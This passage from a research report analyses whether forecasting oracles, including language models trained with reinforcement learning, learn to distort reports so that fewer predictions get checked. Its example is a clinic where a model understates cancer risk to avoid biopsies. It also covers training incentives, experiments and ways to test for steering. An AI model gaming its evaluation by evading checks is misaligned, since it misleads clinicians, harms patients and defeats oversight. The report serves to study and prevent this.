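Bosse and colleagues automated question resolution with three agents running Gemini 3 Pro, and used Claude Opus 4.5 to settle disagreements. The system made four errors on the 100 questions the expert checked, including two it should have annulled. On their own, the Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, partly because they accepted search-result snippets without checking whether the source was admissible. Gemini 3 Pro was also one of the forecasters. Using the same model for both jobs would be risky with a strategic oracle, although the overlap is not evidence that Gemini favoured its own forecasts.

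Deadlines can distort scores even when the oracle has no influence over the checks. Suppose each patient in a group has a 35% chance of a cancer diagnosis within ten years, spread evenly over that period. After two years, 7% have been diagnosed, and the questions about the rest are still open. If the clinic scores only the resolved questions, every answer is yes, and a prediction of 100% has no loss.

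The clinic can avoid this by waiting until the deadline has passed for the whole group, or by asking for a two-year risk instead. Rubi and Johannes suggest it may be possible to build long-range forecasts from a chain of short ones. But an oracle scored only on what resolves within each period still has an incentive to delay the hard questions.

Waiting for outcomes can also delay later questions if people keep using the oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a new oracle to start once the previous one has shut down, which happens immediately unless there is an erasure. If outcomes take a year and each question has its own 1% chance of erasure, the clinic would ask about 100 questions on average before having to wait a year. It could use one erasure event for many questions, but an erasure would then hide all their answers.

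The clinic could also assign the oracle a loss of 0.25 for every voided question, the highest expected loss an honest report can have. The oracle would then never gain from a void if it reported honestly, but it might gain by lying to prevent one. For a patient with a true risk of 0.95, a report that is wrong by 0.06 reduces the oracle's expected loss if it lowers the chance of a void from 8% to 6.3%. This incentive is less harmful than it would be for biopsies if preventing a void only requires a clearer record.

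Another option is to record a default outcome when a question can't be resolved. Suppose the clinic records "no cancer" whenever an audit fails, and the failure rate stays at 8% whatever the oracle reports. For a patient with a 0.35 probability of cancer, the oracle's best report is then 0.35 × 0.92 ≈ 0.32. If the failure rate depends on the report, the oracle can influence the recorded outcome instead of whether the question counts.

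With either rule, the clinic should log every drawn question, including those that never resolve. Someone outside the clinic could then compare void rates across different reports. They would need about 3,000 drawn questions at each report to distinguish a rate of 9.4% from 8%.

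## Whether training produces a predictor that acts on the incentive

Even when a score rewards steering, training may not produce a predictor that steers. Christiano's reply to Turner, that gradient descent would not optimise for tampering, raises the same doubt about the clinic example. An oracle that reports 0.29 for patients whose true probability is 0.35 gets a lower measured loss, but it will learn to do this only if its training responds to that improvement, which is true of some common training methods but not others.

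### The two parts of the gradient

The calculation here is original to this report. Most models learn by gradient ascent, which nudges each of the model's adjustable numbers in the direction that raises its score. Call one of those numbers θ, and let the report p depend on it. As before, r(p) is the probability of a check, S(p, q) is the expected score of a checked answer, and an unchecked answer scores zero. By the product rule, the expected score r(p)S(p, q) changes with θ at the rate

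[r(p)S′(p, q) + r′(p)S(p, q)] × dp/dθ,

where S′ is the slope of S in p. The first part comes from changes in the accuracy of checked answers, and the second from changes in the chance of a check.

Supervised training follows only the first part. The clinic collects the biopsy results, works out how a small change in each checked report would have changed its score, and adjusts the model accordingly. This training treats the set of returned cases as fixed. Checked reports contribute S′ and unchecked ones contribute nothing, so the average adjustment is r(p)S′(p, q).

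Reinforcement learning on the measured score reinforces both accurate predictions and reports that keep a prediction from being resolved. The model tries different reports, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely, whatever the reason for the reward. A report that prevents the biopsy that would have resolved it gets a reward of zero, which is better than the penalty for any nonzero Brier loss.

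In the version of the clinic where the chance of a biopsy rises linearly from 0.5 at a reported risk of 0 to 1 at a reported risk of 1, an honest report of 0.35 gives S′ = 0, S = −0.2275 and r′ = 0.5. The first part is therefore zero and the second is about −0.114. Supervised training leaves the report at 0.35, while reinforcement learning lowers it until the two parts cancel, at about 0.256.

When finished models are chosen by their measured scores, the choice also depends on both parts, regardless of how each model was trained. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid letting deployment outcomes influence the choice of later predictors.

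Training can also find gains on the far side of a threshold if the model's reports vary enough. Under the clinic's original rule, tiny adjustments around 0.35 never reach the gain from reporting below 0.30. But if the reports vary around 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of them fall below 0.30. Those score zero while the others lose about 0.23 each, so training makes low reports more common.

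Reinforcement learning doesn't have to work this way. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme for cases where only the chosen option's result is observed, as when a message goes to one department and nobody learns whether another would have been right. The model samples an option from its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the choice is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. On average, the update is exactly half the supervised update for the Brier loss. The update formula divides by the probability of the choice, which has the same effect as inverse-probability weighting.

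### When a score is missing

Reinforcement learning usually compares each reward with a baseline, such as an average of other rewards, and adjusts the model according to the difference. If training drops an unchecked answer, the effect is the same as giving it a reward equal to the baseline, since neither changes the model. With a baseline of b, the push on an honest report is therefore

r′(q)[G(q) − b].

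This is the earlier formula for a fixed payment, with b in place of k. The choice of baseline decides how much steering the training rewards. For the patient at 0.35, under the gradual rule:

| Training method | Push on an honest report |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on checked answers | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, unchecked answers score zero | −0.114 |
| Reinforcement learning, unchecked answers dropped, baseline is the clinic's average | −0.053 |
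| Reinforcement learning, unchecked answers dropped, baseline is the average of other attempts on the same patient | about 0 |

The third row assumes equal numbers of patients at 0.35 and 0.95. Honest reports for these patients have an average checked loss of 0.121 under this rule.

Many forecasting systems use a baseline like the one in the last row. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at each question, and training compares each attempt with the group's average. Suppose the clinic shows doctors one of these attempts, picked at random, and scores the whole group only if they order a biopsy. If the doctors see 0.29, no attempt is scored and the model doesn't change. If they see 0.35, they order the biopsy and every attempt is scored. On average, attempts at 0.35 then score better than those at 0.29. Training therefore favours honesty for the same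 reason joint scoring does. Each attempt competes with the model's other attempts at the same question, so the question's difficulty cancels out.

That protection depends on all the attempts sharing one patient. In a simulation, each attempt might get its own copy of the patient and score zero if that copy goes home untested. An attempt that predicts 0.29 then scores above the group average, so training rewards steering again.

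### Four routes to steering

Gradients only partly determine whether a predictor acts on the incentive. *Joint Scoring Rules* lists four ways a predictor might come to exploit its influence over outcomes even if nobody deliberately trains it to. All four apply equally to influence over which predictions get checked.

A model might search possible answers for the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to in training. In the discussion of his post on counterfactual oracles, Wei Dai contrasted a model that minimises the true distance between its answer and the label with one that minimises the number the grading system computes. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so training on those episodes can't favor either one. Likewise, a model that reports honest probabilities and one that looks for the best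 measured score would give the clinic the same answers as long as the reports didn't affect the checks.

Training on historical data does not resolve this ambiguity. A predictor trained on old biopsies may later be used in a clinic where doctors act on its reports. If it has learned to look for the best-scoring answer, it could start reporting 0.29 once it can take the threshold into account, even though no training update rewarded that.

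Selection outside the training run could also favor predictors that act on the incentive. Hudson gives population-based training and economic competition as examples. If hospitals buy whichever predictor has the best published accuracy, a company could win their contracts because its model keeps hard-to-predict patients out of the accuracy figures, even if the company never intended this. Developers may also build powerful models with methods that don't use gradients, and an argument about which incentives gradient descent follows would not apply to those models.

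Selection requires the least capability, because the model doesn't need to understand the clinic or be able to plan, both of which search requires. In Zhang and colleagues' audit experiment, language models mostly avoided checks once the prompt spelled out the rewards. This suggests some models would act on a steering opportunity they recognised, but it provides little evidence about whether training would teach them to look for one.

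### An experiment on population-based training

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the selection route directly. They call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as though it were absent. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive without any change to the score.

In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first doesn't vary at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. This raises the squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it later.

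Ordinary gradient descent almost never produced a predictor that acted on the incentive. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which at regular intervals replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies from the best 20% and randomly changed settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, learners often came to give up accuracy now to make later predictions easier. Shorter intervals also made this more common, because they allowed more rounds of selection.

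Selection had this effect even when it took place after every step, so the effect does not depend on selection covering a longer period than the learner does. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that sacrifices accuracy now has probably done so before and is already benefiting, so it looks better when learners are compared.

One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the future easier, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next. This brought the unwanted behaviour close to its ordinary level in the simple tests, but the behaviour still occurred up to 20% of the time in a second test with ten learners and selection at every step.

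The most realistic experiment simulated a news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Users who like the top article come back more often, and the others drift away. Reading about a topic also increases interest in it. In 20 paired trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Context swapping did not work well here.

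The recommender is the closest of these tests to the clinic, because a user who leaves produces no more clicks to predict, just as a patient who goes home produces no biopsy result. But the recommendations also changed what the remaining users clicked, so the experiment cannot separate an effect on which cases get scored from an effect on the outcomes. In Hudson's later toy experiments, networks learned to steer a decision maker when training took their influence into account, but their predictions also affected which outcomes occurred.

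The clinic's incentive is also more immediate than the one in the simple tests. Hiding a patient improves the oracle's score on that patient, so an oracle could act on the incentive without giving any weight to future scores. Moving oracles between clinics would not remove this incentive, because the oracle gets the benefit before it is moved.

### Whether oracles would care about later questions

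Audits and counterfactual scoring remove the gain from hiding today's patient, but an oracle that cares about later scores can still use today's answer to get easier questions. Commenters on Wei Dai's post disagreed about whether training would produce such an oracle. Evan Hubinger called this concern for later scores "non-myopia" and described two possible causes. Population-based training explicitly rewards performance across episodes, so any fault lies in what the developer chose to reward. Ordinary training rewards only the current episode, but it might still produce a model with longer-term aims if such models are simpler or easier to find. Hubinger thought this quite plausible.

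Wei Dai doubted that training, at least by gradient descent, would produce a predictor that acts on this incentive. Some of a far-sighted model's parameters probably control how far ahead it plans. As long as planning ahead worsens the current score, training should keep adjusting those parameters until the model optimizes only for the present episode.

Hubinger replied that reinforcement learning often sets how much later steps count within an episode, but not how much later episodes count, so a model that can detect its effect on the next episode might naturally plan for that episode too. Wei Dai answered that an oracle trained by supervised learning needs no steps within an episode, and that a developer using reinforcement learning could give later steps no weight.

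Wei Dai's argument requires training episodes in which looking ahead worsens the model's score. In the clinic's two-question example, reporting 0.29 instead of 0.35 worsens the expected score by 0.0036 if the answer is erased. This penalty is small, but it discourages looking ahead. On historical questions, the model's predictions don't affect later questions, so a disposition to look ahead doesn't worsen the score and training doesn't select against it.

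Christiano said most algorithms in use are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimising reward within each episode. Christiano saw no mechanical way to check this for a new algorithm, so a developer has to ask whether the algorithm would make policies with a particular property more likely to emerge, such as policies that earn high rewards in later episodes.

Krueger and colleagues found that an agent set to ignore later rewards can still behave as if it were pursuing them. Their second test is a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next one by 1. They used Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and set it to ignore all later rewards. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly cooperated after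 cooperating, when rewards were higher, and defected after defecting, when they were lower. As a result, its reward estimates for the two actions were about equal.

An oracle could learn the same false lesson. If it has understated risks for some time and the clinic's questions have become easier as a result, a learner that doesn't track this cause may attribute the good score to today's low report.

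Ofer raised another possibility, that an oracle concerned only with the current episode might try to bring about many copies of itself that are almost certain to score well, in the hope of being one of them. Christiano replied that episodic training would penalise this if it happened during training. Both thought the remaining problem was that training could produce a model with the wrong aim, and Wei Dai concluded that solving that problem in general would be better than blocking each version of it separately.

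### Language models trained on resolved questions

Developers now train language models using reinforcement learning with a Brier reward, a combination that is risky according to the gradient calculation. Most of these systems are protected because their answers don't affect which questions resolve.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and in a second set of experiments added 100,000 questions generated by another system. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to write questions from old news articles and another to filter them, which left about 52,000. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead asked about events that had not happened yet. Each evening, it gave three small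 open models a batch of questions about the following day, then looked up the outcomes 24 hours later.

| Study | Who supplied the questions | Had the events happened before training? | Could answers affect which questions resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Polymarket and an automated generator | Yes | No |
| Chandak and colleagues | Two other language models | Yes | No |
| Ye and colleagues | Polymarket | Yes | No |
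| Han and colleagues | Templates filled from 72 websites | No | Only if someone acted on them |

Mantic, a forecasting company, also used past questions for the system described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Han and colleagues put the number of questions at about 10,000.

FutureWorld comes closest to giving a model an opportunity to steer. Over five days, an average of about 36% of its questions had no retrievable outcome at the scheduled time, and training discarded them. A gap that large would matter if forecasts influenced it, but Han and colleagues attribute it to late publication, postponement and cancellation, and no one in their set-up acts on the forecasts. They also used GRPO, so each update compared four attempts at the same question. Even if one published forecast had affected whether a question resolved, the model would have had little reason to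 steer, because training dropped all four attempts at an unresolved question together.

These models have one direct way to avoid a score, which is to give an answer the grader can't read. Turtel and colleagues and Han and colleagues both assign such answers a reward of −1 in training. An honest forecast never has an expected reward below −0.25, so giving an unreadable answer is always worse. If they had instead left unreadable answers out of a published average, a model could have improved its average by garbling its answers to the hardest questions.

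The model in Chandak and colleagues' study also chooses what claim the grader checks. It names an answer, such as the next prime minister of Ukraine, and states a probability o that it is right. It scores 1 − (1 − o)² if the answer is right and −o² if it is wrong. This is Armstrong and O'Rourke's scoring rule with g(o) = o², so an honest model does best by naming the most likely answer. Training on this rule alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, so Chandak and colleagues added a separate reward for correct answers.

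Selecting questions because they have resolved can distort results even without steering, as with the ten-year cancer forecasts. Turtel and colleagues therefore limited their test set to questions originally due to close by the time they assembled it. Ye and colleagues chose between saved versions of AlphaBet using a separate set of past events. They did this as ordinary good practice, but it also matters for steering, because no version could look better by changing which events counted.

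None of these studies set out to test for steering. They measured accuracy, calibration and, in one case, simulated trading profits. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, find similarly limited evidence on the more familiar problem of forecasts that change outcomes. They warn that published forecasts can influence markets, but say existing evaluations do not yet establish such effects.

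Some indirect evidence suggests that training responds to the details of a scoring rule. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five rules that all reward honesty, using questions about resolved news events. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, while the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and calibration. A reward for steering could plausibly affect a model's behavior too, but the models in that comparison could not influence which predictions were resolved.

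### A distortion that resembles steering

A model can also learn to report 0.29 for a patient at 0.35 because of how its training processes the scores. The standard version of GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues prove that this can change the probability that training pushes the model to report, even with a proper scoring rule. When the group contains many attempts, training in effect divides the honest probability of each outcome by the standard deviation of the attempts' scores under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

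For a patient at 0.35, suppose the attempts vary slightly around the honest report. Under the Brier rule, their scores vary 1.3/0.7 ≈ 1.9 times as much if the patient has cancer as if she does not. The update therefore aims for

(0.35/1.3) / (0.35/1.3 + 0.65/0.7) ≈ 0.22.

As the reports fall, the imbalance grows and pushes them further towards zero. In the clinic, reports for the whole lower-risk group would drop below the threshold and their biopsies would end, even though the predictor gets no reward for avoiding checks.

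Turtel and colleagues observed this kind of overconfidence. Without extra safeguards, the standard method put 39.3% of forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9% when they left out the division. Ye and colleagues also found that the division made probabilities worse, though it hardly affected how often the outcome rated most likely occurred. Anyone testing for steering first has to rule out the division as the cause of overconfident forecasts.

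### An experiment that would isolate steering

None of the experiments above varies only how a model's answer affects the chance that it will be checked. The following design, original to this report, would do so. Researchers would start with questions whose true probabilities they had set themselves, such as draws from urns with described contents. There is a partial precedent in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, where Levy (2026) trained models on real events and on artificial problems that simulate parts of the training process.

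The researchers would fix every outcome before training, so no answer could change it. After each answer, a program would use the gradual rule from the clinic to decide whether to reveal the outcome to the training process. The probability of revealing it would be at least one half, so inverse-probability weights would never exceed 2 and would add little noise. An attempt would score zero if its outcome wasn't revealed, and the program would make a separate random draw for each attempt.

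Theory predicts these reports for questions with a true probability of 0.35:

| Training arm | Predicted report |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, every answer checked | 0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning, random checks that ignore the answer | 0.35 |
| Supervised training, checks depend on the answer | 0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning, checks depend on the answer, no weights | 0.26 |
| The same, with inverse-probability weights | 0.35 |
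| The same, no weights, with low reports checked more often | 0.42 |

The second arm would check as many answers as the fourth, so comparing the two would separate the effect of steering from that of having less data. The last arm reverses the rule, so the chance of a check falls from 100% at a report of 0 to 50% at a report of 1. A model that steers should then report too high instead of too low, whereas one that has only become overconfident should report too low under both rules.

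Another arm could reveal or hide the outcome for a whole group of attempts at once. If the calculation about group averages is right, steering should largely disappear in that arm even without weights. To test the selection route, researchers could train many models by the supervised method, repeatedly copy those with the best measured scores, and see whether their reports drift.

The researchers could then run the same arms on real questions that have already resolved. Nobody knows the true probabilities of such events, but the researchers would have all the outcomes, including those they hid from training. They could compare the arms' reports on identical questions and score every answer. Compared with a model from the random-check arm, a model that steers should score better on the questions its training checked and worse on the full set.

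Testing how a model generalises from historical data requires a different comparison. Researchers would train a model while choosing which forecasts to check without regard to its answers, then tell it in a prompt that only forecasts above 0.30 will be scored. A control prompt would mention the same threshold but say that every forecast will be scored. If forecasts just above 0.30 fell below it only under the first prompt, the model would be avoiding checks even though its training had never rewarded it for doing so.
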